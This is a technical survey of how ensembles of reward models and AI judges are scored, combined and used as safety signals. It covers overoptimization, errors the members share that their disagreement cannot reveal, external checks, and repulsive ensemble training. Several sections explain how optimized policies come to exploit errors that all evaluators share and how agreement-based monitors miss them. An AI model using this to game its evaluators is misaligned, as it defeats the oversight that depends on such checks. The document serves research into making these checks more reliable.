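# Diversity and agreement in ensembles of reward models and AI judges used as safety signals

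## Reward models, ensembles and what counts as a safety signal

A reward model learns from human preferences to give a piece of text a numerical score. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to consult on every output. An AI judge serves the same purpose, but is a general language model prompted to grade or classify an output. Both make mistakes, so developers often run several of them on the same output and combine their scores. The group is called an ensemble, and each model in it is a member. The members' disagreement is the spread of their scores on one output. Engineers can treat a wide spread as a warning and a narrow one as reassurance, but how much they can rely on either depends on whether the members make the same errors.

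### From preferences to a score

Training starts from pairs. A person sees a prompt x and two responses to it, and marks the better one. The reward model, usually a pretrained language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, learns to score the preferred response higher. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, links scores to choices. It puts the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at

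P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so if a reward model added 5 to its score for every response to one prompt, its predictions would stay the same. This doesn't matter for a single model, which only has to rank responses to the same prompt, but it does matter for an ensemble. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the median and minimum of several scores are meaningless if each member has settled on its own constant. They therefore added a training term that pulls the two scores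 in each pair towards a sum of zero. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, note that high variance across an ensemble can reflect either real uncertainty or merely members that reached different but equivalent solutions.

AI judges also have this problem, because one judge may give top marks freely and another hardly ever. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat reward models and judges as one kind of evaluator. They subtract an offset from each member's score and divide by a scale, estimating both on data reserved for this. Even then, a member can be too generous on a particular prompt. Disagreement is meaningful only when the scores are on a common scale. If they aren't, much of the apparent disagreement may come only from mismatched zero points.

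### What optimization does to a reward model

The scores then steer another model, the policy. Best-of-n does this without touching the policy's weights: the policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

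maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the policy before this stage. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities that π gives to responses have moved from those of π₀. The weight λ sets the price of moving. The same yardstick applies to best-of-n, where the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 16 responses costs about 1.8 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and choosing the best of 12,500 costs about 8.4.

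Optimizing against a reward model favors responses that the model overrates. Suppose the score is true quality plus some error. The top-scoring response out of thousands is probably good, but its error is probably positive too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for the case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Expected quality then rises with the score at the rate Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)), so if the two variances are equal, each one-point gain in score brings only half a point of quality on average. Under these assumptions alone, though, further optimization would never make the outputs worse on average.

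Because human labels are expensive, Gao and his co-authors used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. When they optimized against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy, so it peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

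This pattern, in which the score keeps rising under training or selection while true quality stalls or falls, is called overoptimization. A fall in true quality means that the errors do not behave like the noise the formula assumes, or that something besides noise is contributing. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a likely mechanism, in which the preference data stay fixed while optimization moves the policy's outputs away from those data, into regions where no human comparisons corrected the reward model.

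A KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy near its starting point, but it does not correct the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping, since the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty. They caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

More preference data repairs errors, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. Their theory caps the achievable gain at roughly the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL budget. When data is the limit, doubling the gain would take roughly M⁴ comparisons. The measured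 peaks fit this well as M went from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. Both studies also measure quality with a larger reward model, which may share some of the proxies' errors.

### Several members instead of one

An ensemble is another way to address the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues say the method helps on the assumption that different models make different errors. A response that exploits a fault in one member should then get a low score from another.

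The members of an ensemble need not differ much in how they are trained. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the first study of ensembles against overoptimization in language models, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five members with identical data and settings. Only the random seed varied, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble whose members are even more alike, sharing one frozen language model and having only 20,480 trainable parameters across all their output layers. Those members still disagreed on the same prompt-response pairs, but their disagreement may not reveal errors that come from the shared model.

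The case for panels of AI judges rests on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which holds that if each voter is right more often than not and votes independently, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as voters are added. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested the idea with nine judges from seven model families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The panel carried about as much information as two independent votes, even though judges from rival companies look like independent voters.

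An ensemble is diverse if its members would score some possible outputs differently, and this diversity shows as disagreement only on those outputs. It is separate from the diversity of a policy's outputs. A policy may give varied or near-identical answers to one prompt, and Kohli cites work by Jiang and colleagues that found language models strikingly homogeneous on open-ended tasks, even across model families. Output diversity affects which answers best-of-n can choose from, but it doesn't determine whether two reward models would score a given answer alike.

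For a safety signal, diversity means only differences between ensemble members, not disagreement among human raters. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%, and in some experiments they flipped a quarter of their training labels to imitate it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two outputs that split raters evenly should get equal scores. Five members can all learn this and agree perfectly about a pair that divides people. They can also give very different scores to an output that every rater would reject. Xu and colleagues separate the two kinds of disagreement because a stronger judge can help where the reward model lacks data but can do little where people themselves differ.

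### Two bad outputs

In a constructed example, five reward models score two outputs that are both actually bad. The models share a scale on which 0 is the average score for the policy's ordinary outputs.

| Output | Members' scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |

On output A, four members are wrong and one is right, so the ensemble can use the spread in their scores as a signal. On output B, all five make the same error, and nothing in their scores distinguishes B from an excellent output. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores from inside an ensemble cannot identify an error common to all its members, so a cleverer formula would not help. Detecting such an error requires an external check, such as a human label or an exact verifier.

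Both kinds of error occur in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example of each from models they trained on dialogue data. In the first, a single reward model scored an off-topic reply as good, but the ensemble gave it a lower score. In the second, every member of the ensemble gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question.

### Three uses, three assumptions

The most direct use of disagreement is as a penalty in training. Instead of the average score, the policy receives a reward that falls when members disagree, such as the lowest score in the ensemble or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. This assumes that whenever an output gets a high score it does not deserve, at least one member does not score it highly. According to Coste and colleagues, the lowest-score rule prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the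 true reward. With a variance penalty, the dissent must also be large enough to outweigh the other scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with ten members, of which eight score a suspect response high and two flag it. How far the reward drops then depends on the rule, and each rule makes its own assumption about how the scores are distributed.

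Output A meets the condition and loses its reward, while B keeps all of its own. The penalty widens B's lead over A from 1 point under the mean to 5 points under the lowest-score rule. B would also beat a good output that all five members scored at 1. Training against such a reward removes the errors that members make separately, but the policy can still drift towards errors they share.

Disagreement among ensemble members can also be a reason to seek another opinion, from a human or from a slower and better judge. This works as long as the members disagree more often where they are wrong and the second reviewer does better on those cases. Xu and colleagues found that both conditions held for a reward model that compares two responses at a time. Its accuracy fell as its uncertainty rose on two benchmarks, and sending the uncertain pairs to a strong AI judge worked better than sending the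 same number of pairs chosen at random. Their uncertainty estimate came from a single model that measures how far an input lies from its training data, so the result supports routing uncertain cases but does not show that ensemble disagreement would work as well.

How much routing helps depends a good deal on the measure used. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that routing by the margin between a judge's scores captured only 5% of the gain from ideal routing, since a narrow margin may reflect a hard prompt rather than an unsure judge. Routing by the width of confidence intervals requested from the judge captured 26%. A good measure of disagreement would send A to the second judge but not B, so a better second judge would not help with B.

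Treating agreement as grounds to proceed requires a stronger assumption than treating disagreement as a warning, because members must seldom agree on a bad output. Disagreement can be a good warning even when they often do. If 20 of 100 outputs are bad and the members disagree on only five, all of them bad, then every disagreement correctly identifies a bad output. Yet 15 of the 95 outputs on which the members agree are also bad, which is about 16% and hardly better than the 20% overall. Measured results are less bleak, but they also show that judges can agree on wrong answers. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

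*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a procedure based on agreement between models that generate outputs, not models that judge them. It tends to release an output only if several models could have produced it with similar probability, and otherwise it abstains. Its safety guarantee is useful only if enough of the models are safe on the given prompt, and it will seldom return an answer unless the safe models overlap in the outputs they would produce. If every model is unsafe on a prompt, the result is unsafe too. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir therefore expect the method to work better against a backdoor that an attacker has planted in a few of the models than against a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats safety training, because some jailbreaks work on many models at once.

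## What disagreement measures and which errors it misses

Members of an ensemble disagree only where their errors differ, so disagreement reveals one part of their error and misses the rest. To work out how large each part is, Afrin and Shihab write the score that member j gives to response y on prompt x as a sum of three terms:

r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y).

Here q is the true quality of the response. The offset b_j is how much member j overscores or underscores all responses to this prompt. The error e_j is the remainder, which varies from response to response. It averages zero over the policy's responses to the prompt because the offset includes any average error.

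The error is e_j = c + u_j, where the shared part c is the same for all members and the individual part u_j is specific to member j. Suppose all members overrate long answers, and one of them also underrates answers with bullet points. On a long answer with bullet points, the length bias belongs to c and the bullet-point bias to that member's u_j. If every response to a prompt were equally long, the length bias would raise all the scores by the same amount, so it would be part of the offset and would not change which response best-of-n picks.

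### Putting the members on one scale

Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between a member's scores, so each member can have an arbitrary offset. For the same two responses, one member may return 7 and 5 and another 1 and −1. Both predict that 88% of raters will prefer the first response. The two members agree on everything that their training determined, but the variance of their scores is 9 on each response. The lowest-score rule would take the second member's score both times, so the first member would have no effect.

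Eisenstein and colleagues correct this with a centring term. For a preferred response with score r⁺ and a rejected one with score r⁻, the training loss becomes

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²,

where η is a small positive number. The first term depends only on the difference between the scores and the second only on their sum. Training can therefore keep the lead of 2 and move the sum to zero, after which both members return 1 and −1. The term acts only on training pairs, so offsets may still drift apart on unfamiliar prompts. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as toxicity ratings, have no free constant and need no correction.

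Centring every prompt at zero does no harm in best-of-n, but it can when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, for instance to build a training set. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) kept the top 30% of such a pool, first by raw score and then after subtracting the mean score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. The subtraction left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six reward models in their main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Some prompts had better responses than others, and the raw scores partly reflected this, even in models trained only on pairs. An ensemble used for pooled selection therefore needs to remove the differences between its members' offsets while keeping what the offsets have in common.

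### How much error averaging removes

Suppose that the members' offsets are now equal. Each member's error has variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two different members. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances in it. With J members there are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing the total by J² gives the variance of the average error ē:

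Var(ē) = σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρ).

Disagreement D is the variance of the members' scores on one output, that is, the square of the standard deviation. Quality and the common offset are the same for all members and cancel, which leaves only the errors. For any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance around that average. Taking expectations, σ² = Var(ē) + E[D], and so

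E[D] = σ²((J − 1)/J)(1 − ρ).

For a given σ, all the error variance that does not appear as disagreement stays in the average score. If the offsets differ across members, their variance adds to the expected disagreement on every response to the prompt.

The effective number of votes expresses the same loss as a head count:

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

The average error has variance σ²/J_eff, just as if J_eff independent members had produced it. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to correct for respondents who resemble each other. For four members with σ = 1, the formulas give:

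| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.08 |

The panel with ρ = 0.9 is the more dangerous of the two correlated panels, because the error variance of its average score is nearly 50% higher. Its members also disagree only a fifth as much, so an engineer who took low disagreement as a sign of safety would choose it. Adding members barely helps, because J_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, even a hundred members are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which puts the ceiling at about 2.6.

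This comparison holds only between panels whose members are equally accurate, so disagreement alone is not enough to rank panels by risk. For example, a panel with σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.5 has an expected disagreement of 0.75 and an average-error variance of 1.25, both higher than for either correlated panel in the table.

If the individual errors are independent of each other and of the shared error, disagreement measures how much they add to the variance of the average error. Their contribution is E[D]/(J − 1), which is 0.125 out of 0.625 for the panel with ρ = 0.5 and 0.025 out of 0.925 for the panel with ρ = 0.9. Disagreement contains no information about the remaining 0.5 and 0.9, which are the variance of the shared error.

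All of these figures are averages over many outputs, but a safety signal has to work on individual outputs. If the errors are normally distributed with the same variances and correlations everywhere, disagreement on an output is statistically independent of the average error on it, just as the mean and variance of a normal sample are independent. Flagging the outputs with the most disagreement would then catch no more overrated outputs than flagging at random. Disagreement can work as a warning only if individual errors are larger on some outputs, such as those unlike the training data, and the average error is larger on those outputs too.

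Afrin and Shihab also tried using disagreement to choose training data. They trained a policy by direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without using a reward model during training. One version used the prompts on which the judges disagreed most, and the other used an equal number of random prompts. Over three training runs each, the disagreement version scored 0.023 higher on average with a held-out judge, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069. Three runs are too few to show whether choosing prompts by disagreement helps.

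When the true answers are known, researchers can measure how much of the models' error is shared and how much is individual. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) did this for language models that simulate survey respondents, a task that differs from scoring outputs but has the same statistical structure. Six models estimated how people in 12 countries had answered 60 survey questions, and 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six. About two thirds of this shared part was the same in every country, so that portion cancels when a researcher compares two countries, much as a prompt offset cancels in best-of-n.

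Disagreement was a much better warning for differences between countries, where the shared error common to all countries cancelled. For these differences, an invalid estimate had greater disagreement than a valid one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for estimates about a single country (50% would be chance). The shared error that varied from country to country, which made up 21% of the original variance, remained in the comparisons and could not be detected from disagreement.

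### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab's proof that no statistic computed from the scores can recover the shared error takes only a few lines. Choose any function h(x, y) whose average over the policy's responses to each prompt is zero. Add it to the quality and subtract it from every member's error:

q′ = q + h, e′_j = e_j − h.

Then q′ + b_j + e′_j = r_j, so every score is unchanged, and so is anything computed from the scores, including their mean, the disagreement and the correlations between members' scores. But the average error has changed by −h, and no calculation on the scores can determine which version is true.

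Suppose half the responses to each prompt are long and half are short, and every member of an ensemble scores the long ones 2 points higher. The long responses may really be 2 points better, or length may make no difference to quality, with every member overrating long responses by 1 point and underrating short ones by 1 point. Both situations produce the same scores, however many members the ensemble has.

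The same ambiguity arises for questions that have a single correct answer when nobody knows that answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Four of the six errors came from a convention or rule of thumb that the models shared. In one of these, a question about an enthalpy of formation, all the models made the same modeling assumption and got the same wrong number.

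The proof allows h to be any function, so an assumption that rules out some functions can get around the limit. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) makes such an assumption. It attributes the correlations among judges' scores to a few hidden factors, and assumes that the factor behind the strongest shared variation is quality and the others are biases, such as a preference for length.

With 11 to 20 judges, the method had a lower error than plain averaging on all six datasets of numerical ratings, including 9% lower on UltraFeedback. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, the same version picked the preferred response 54% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple majority vote. A second version, which makes different assumptions about the scores, reached 70%. The gains thus depend on choosing a structure that fits the data, and the choice can't be confirmed from the scores alone.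 If the judges' strongest shared factor is a bias towards length, the method will treat length as quality. Training a policy against the judges could make that more likely, because training favors responses with features that the judges all overrate. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings as an external check where the assumption may fail.

### What an external check adds, and what its noise does

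If a sample of outputs has true quality labels, subtracting each label from the average score gives the error directly. Zerhoudi estimated the models' shared bias on each question from human answers in seven countries, then subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129 (on proportions between 0 and 1). Disagreement between the models did not change, because the correction shifted all their estimates by the same amount. Using biases from unrelated questions instead raised the error to 0.246, so the improvement came from the human answers to each specific question.

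Checks on language models are often noisy because the "true" quality comes from another model. Suppose the check returns q + η, where η has variance τ² and is independent of the members' errors. Subtracting this from each member's score leaves e_j − η, with the same η for every member. The measured variance of the average error is then Var(ē) + τ², while disagreement is unchanged, so noise in the check looks exactly like shared error.

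In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance was 0.625, the value for four members with ρ = 0.5. The measured variance rose to 0.871 with noise of variance 0.25, to 1.121 with noise of variance 0.5, and to 1.626 with noise of variance 1. At the highest noise level, the panel would appear to have about 1.2 effective votes instead of the true 1.6.

A second check can remove this distortion. The auditor measures each error once against each check and computes the covariance between the two measurements. If the two checks' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, the noise averages out. In the simulation, the estimates stayed between 0.621 and 0.623. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the checks work in different ways, for example when one is an exact verifier and the other is a held-out judge.

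A check that shares the panel's errors is worse than a noisy one, because it hides those errors, while noise makes them look larger. If the check's error equals c, the audit measures only e_j − c = u_j, and the shared error disappears. Two reward models from different families may not be safe checks either. Afrin and Shihab found that the rankings from a Llama-based model and a Mistral-based model had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, and there was no exact answer to show which.

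### How selection exploits the remaining error

Variance describes typical errors, whereas best-of-n favors overrated responses. Afrin and Shihab bound the damage on the assumption that the average error z on each response is sub-Gaussian with parameter v, which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. For n responses and any λ > 0, this implies

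E[max z] ≤ (log n)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log n / v), where it equals √(2v log n). The selected response's error cannot exceed the largest error among the n responses, so on average the ensemble overstates that response's quality by at most √(2v log n) plus the average offset.

The ensemble can also lose quality by picking the wrong response. The selected response scores at least as high as the truly best one, so its quality can fall short by at most the difference between their errors. The offset cancels in that difference, and the expected loss is at most 2√(2v log n).

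For n = 16 and normally distributed errors, the overstatement is at most 1.86 for the panel with ρ = 0.5 (v = 0.625) and at most 2.26 for the panel with ρ = 0.9 (v = 0.925). The corresponding limits on lost quality are 3.72 and 4.53. Going from 16 to 256 responses doubles log n and raises every limit by 41%.

These limits are loose, especially for lost quality. Afrin and Shihab simulated normally distributed errors in 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of responses. The average overstatement was at most 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality was at most 12% of its limit.

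The bound's assumptions matter more than its looseness. It requires large errors to be rare, which a measured variance does not establish, and selection finds even a few extreme errors. The responses must also come from the distribution for which v holds. The bound extends to a search that reacts to earlier scores only if, given any earlier results, the next error still averages zero and obeys the same limit on large values. Training a policy against the ensemble can break this condition by moving the policy's outputs to where the members are no longer calibrated. The bound therefore covers selection from a fixed policy better than it covers reinforcement learning, where much overoptimization occurs.

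### Tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab first compared single reward models with panels of two and four on 200 test prompts, using a held-out reward model as the check. Four members from three model families provided about 1.5 effective votes, though noise in the held-out model may have lowered this figure. With 32 responses per prompt, increasing the panel from one member to four reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one policy and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. They tested only one panel of four, so the improvement may partly depend on which models were in it.

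Their second audit avoids this problem by replacing the learned check with exact answers. It uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and all 31 panels that can be formed from five reward models. Three of the models are versions of DeBERTa, and the other two are built on Gemma and Mistral. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 responses to each of 320 problems. Afrin and Shihab reserved 120 problems for the final test and used the rest to fit the combination rules and estimate variances.

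The full panel selected a correct response 2.8 percentage points more often than single members did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Its overstatement was 0.107 lower on the calibrated scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139). Averaging clearly reduced overstatement, but it improved the selected answers only slightly, by an amount only just distinguishable from zero.

No other way of combining the five scores clearly selected better responses than the plain mean. The mean picked a correct response on 12 of the 120 test problems. The lowest-score rule, a penalty on disagreement, and weights based on the members' error covariances each picked correct responses on 13. CARE did so on 11, and the single reward model that had looked best beforehand did so on 9. Only 44 of the problems had a correct answer among their 32 responses, so most of these rules differ by only one or two problems, and a stronger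 policy might well produce a different order. On overstatement, the single model was clearly worse than the mean, by 0.104.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the measured variance into a guarantee for the selected response. They add a safety margin to the estimated variance to allow for the limited number of labelled examples. With 80 pairs of responses, the median estimated variance was 0.017, but the margin was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, rule and number of responses, the guaranteed limit was no tighter than the limit already implied by the range of the scores. They calculate that reducing the margin to the size of the estimated variance would take about 100,000 pairs.

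## How repulsion keeps ensemble members apart

The formulas for averaging and disagreement take the correlation between members' errors as given, but developers can try to lower it during training. They usually give each member a different random seed and rely on chance to make the members differ. Repulsion instead adds a term to training that pushes members apart, either in their weights or in their predictions.

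Lower correlation between members' errors helps only if the members stay about as accurate as before. If four members each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.625. Suppose repulsion lowers the correlation to 0.3 but raises each member's error variance to 1.5. Expected disagreement then roughly doubles, from 0.375 to 0.79, so the ensemble produces more warnings. But its scores become less accurate, because the variance of the average error rises to 0.71.

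### Why separately trained members end up alike

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, attribute the differences between members of an ordinary ensemble to random starting weights, the noise of training on small random batches, and the number of local optima (weight settings that no small change can improve) that training might reach. Nothing prevents two members from reaching the same solution, and once they do, adding more members brings little benefit.

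Ensemble members may become more alike as networks grow. D'Angelo and Fortuin cite Geiger and colleagues, who found that an ensemble's test error approaches that of a single model as the number of parameters goes to infinity. Their informal explanation is that a network gets stuck in a local minimum only where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which becomes less likely as the network grows. Large networks would then depend less on their starting weights. Because the argument concerns a limit, a developer can't use it to predict how similar two reward models with a few billion parameters will be.

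*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (Steger, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) cites later work showing that random initialization alone is enough to keep a handful of members out of the same optimum, because there are so many optima. But two different optima can still produce nearly the same predictions, and disagreement only reflects differences in predictions. Reward models in an ensemble are also more likely to end up alike because they usually start from the same pretrained language model.

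### Pull and push

In the update that D'Angelo and Fortuin propose, every training step moves the weights w_i of member i a little way in the direction

∇ log p(w_i | data) − Σ_j ∇k(w_i, w_j) / Σ_j k(w_i, w_j),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to w_i, the direction of steepest increase. The first term pulls the member towards weights that fit the training data and that the prior (an assumption about weights made before seeing any data) considers plausible. An ordinary ensemble has only this term.

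The second term is the repulsion. The kernel k measures how close two members are:

k(w_i, w_j) = exp(−‖w_i − w_j‖² / h).

The value of k is 1 for identical members and falls towards 0 as they separate, while h sets how far the repulsion reaches. Moving towards a neighbour increases k, so the gradient of k points towards the neighbour, and the minus sign reverses it to push the member away. The sums include member i itself, which adds 1 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator.

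With two members that have a single weight each, h = 1 and a distance of d between them, the push on each is

2d · exp(−d²) / (1 + exp(−d²)).

This gives about 0.44 at a distance of 0.5 and only about 0.07 at a distance of 2. The push peaks at 0.56 when the members are about 0.86 apart. It vanishes at zero distance, so repulsion can only amplify existing differences, and two members that start with identical weights and see identical batches will never separate.

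Now suppose the data and prior favor a weight of 0 and pull a member at w back with strength w, which corresponds to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Without repulsion, both members end at 0. With repulsion, they settle at about 0.52 and −0.52, where the pull and the repulsion are equal, so neither is at the best-fitting value.

The result depends on h. If h is 2 or more in this example, the pull is stronger than the push at every distance, and both members end at 0. D'Angelo and Fortuin's remark that repelling members can never take on the same weights is therefore too strong for a fixed h. Their experiments set h from the median distance between members, so the kernel narrows as the members approach each other and the push doesn't fade. They found this worked better than any fixed value.

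### What the Bayesian result guarantees

The posterior is the probability distribution over the many weights that remain plausible after training data have ruled out others. If ensemble members were drawn from the posterior, their disagreement would match the uncertainty left by the data and the prior. Ordinary training looks for a peak of the posterior, so the spread of an ordinary ensemble does not measure that uncertainty.

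D'Angelo and Fortuin show that their update leads to the posterior if there are enough members. Let ρ be the distribution of the members' weights. The KL divergence from ρ to the posterior falls fastest when each member moves in the direction

∇ log p(w | data) − ∇ log ρ(w).

The second part moves members out of regions where the ensemble is crowded. Nobody can write down ρ for a finite set of members, but a standard estimate places a copy of the kernel on each of the n members and averages them:

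ρ̂(w) = (1/n) Σ_j k(w, w_j).

The gradient of log ρ̂ is the repulsive term in the update. As n grows and the kernel narrows at a suitable rate, the density estimate ρ̂ becomes exact, and the members spread out like samples from the posterior.

These results don't establish how well an ensemble of five members will do. In the two-member example, the posterior has a standard deviation of 1, but the members' standard deviation is 0.52, and no choice of h raises it above 0.53. Steger and colleagues note that ensembles typically have five to ten members, which leaves most peaks of a large network's posterior unexplored. The estimated uncertainty then depends on which few peaks the members happened to find.

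The theory also fixes how strong the repulsion should be. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the average fit per example full weight in the training loss and gives the repulsion a weight of β/N, where N is the number of training examples. The derivation requires β = 1. Developers can increase β to get more diversity, but they then lose the link to the posterior.

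Even an exact posterior would not remove shared error, because it describes only the uncertainty that remains when the labels and the model's assumptions are taken as correct. If raters consistently preferred long answers, every reward model that fits the data well will score long answers higher, and models sampled from the posterior would share this bias. Haußmann and colleagues point out more generally that error from a wrong modelling assumption persists even with unlimited data and perfect training, unless someone changes the assumption.

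### Stein variational gradient descent

The idea of repelling members came from Stein variational gradient descent, which Liu and Wang introduced in 2016. Its update moves member i in the direction

(1/n) Σ_j [k(w_j, w_i) ∇ log p(w_j | data) + ∇k(w_j, w_i)],

where both gradients are now with respect to w_j. The second part is again a push away from neighbours. In the first part, however, the member follows a mixture of all the members' data gradients, weighted by how close they are. For the two members with h = 1, the other member's gradient counts 78% as much as the member's own at a distance of 0.5, and 2% at a distance of 2.

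D'Angelo and Fortuin object to this mixing of gradients because closeness in weights is a poor guide when there are very many weights or when the posterior has several peaks. A member could then follow a gradient that suits only its neighbour's position. In their method, each member keeps its own gradient, so removing the repulsion leaves an ordinary ensemble.

### Different weights, same function

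Repulsion between weights can leave ensemble members with identical outputs, because different weights can produce the same function. For example, a network with one hidden unit computes the same function with weights 3 and 2, which give 2 · max(0, 3x), as with weights 1 and 6, which give 6 · max(0, x). These two weight settings are about 4.5 apart, so with h = 1 the kernel is practically zero and the members no longer repel each other. Reordering the hidden units of a larger network also changes the weights without changing the outputs, and *Precision calibration of calorimeter signals in the ATLAS experiment* (2024) gives this as a reason for applying repulsion to outputs.

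Repulsion in weights can therefore produce an ensemble whose members have very different weights but never disagree. In the second version of their method, D'Angelo and Fortuin compare predictions instead. Two networks can't be compared on every possible input, so each member computes its outputs on a batch of inputs, and the kernel measures the distance between the members' outputs. The update first calculates how the outputs should change, then uses the derivative of each output with respect to each weight to convert this into changes in the weights.

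Reward models' scores have arbitrary offsets, so a member could satisfy the repulsion just by adding a constant to all its scores for a prompt. To produce real diversity, the repulsion would have to act on score differences between responses to the same prompt, or on centred scores.

### Results on image classifiers

D'Angelo and Fortuin began with a one-dimensional regression problem in which the training points form two clusters with a gap between them. Ordinary ensembles and ensembles with repulsion in weights were too confident in the gap. Repulsion in predictions gave a spread close to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally demanding sampling method that served as the gold standard.

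They then trained image classifiers and tested whether the classifiers disagreed more on unfamiliar images. They trained one group on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and used handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images. They trained the other on CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs in ten classes, and used pictures of house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar images. In the table, a flagging rate is the percentage of cases in which an unfamiliar image gets a higher value than a familiar one, so random guessing would give 50%. Entropy measures how evenly the ensemble's average prediction is spread over the classes.

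| Ensemble | FashionMNIST accuracy | Digits flagged by disagreement | CIFAR-10 accuracy | House numbers flagged by disagreement | House numbers flagged by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1 | 97.5 | 85.6 | 73.6 | 84.3 |
| Repulsion in weights | 91.2 | 97.0 | 85.9 | 73.5 | 83.8 |
| Repulsion in predictions | 91.3 | 98.0 | 84.9 | 75.8 | 79.1 |
| Varied training settings | 91.2 | 98.1 | 84.7 | 74.3 | 78.9 |

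Repulsion in weights made the classifiers slightly more accurate but didn't make disagreement a better warning of unfamiliar images. D'Angelo and Fortuin measure diversity as the ratio of disagreement on unfamiliar images to disagreement on familiar ones. For the version in the table, this ratio was 6.38 on FashionMNIST with repulsion in weights and 6.39 without it, and 1.66 and 1.67 on CIFAR-10. These figures don't support their statement that all their methods improve diversity over ordinary ensembles.

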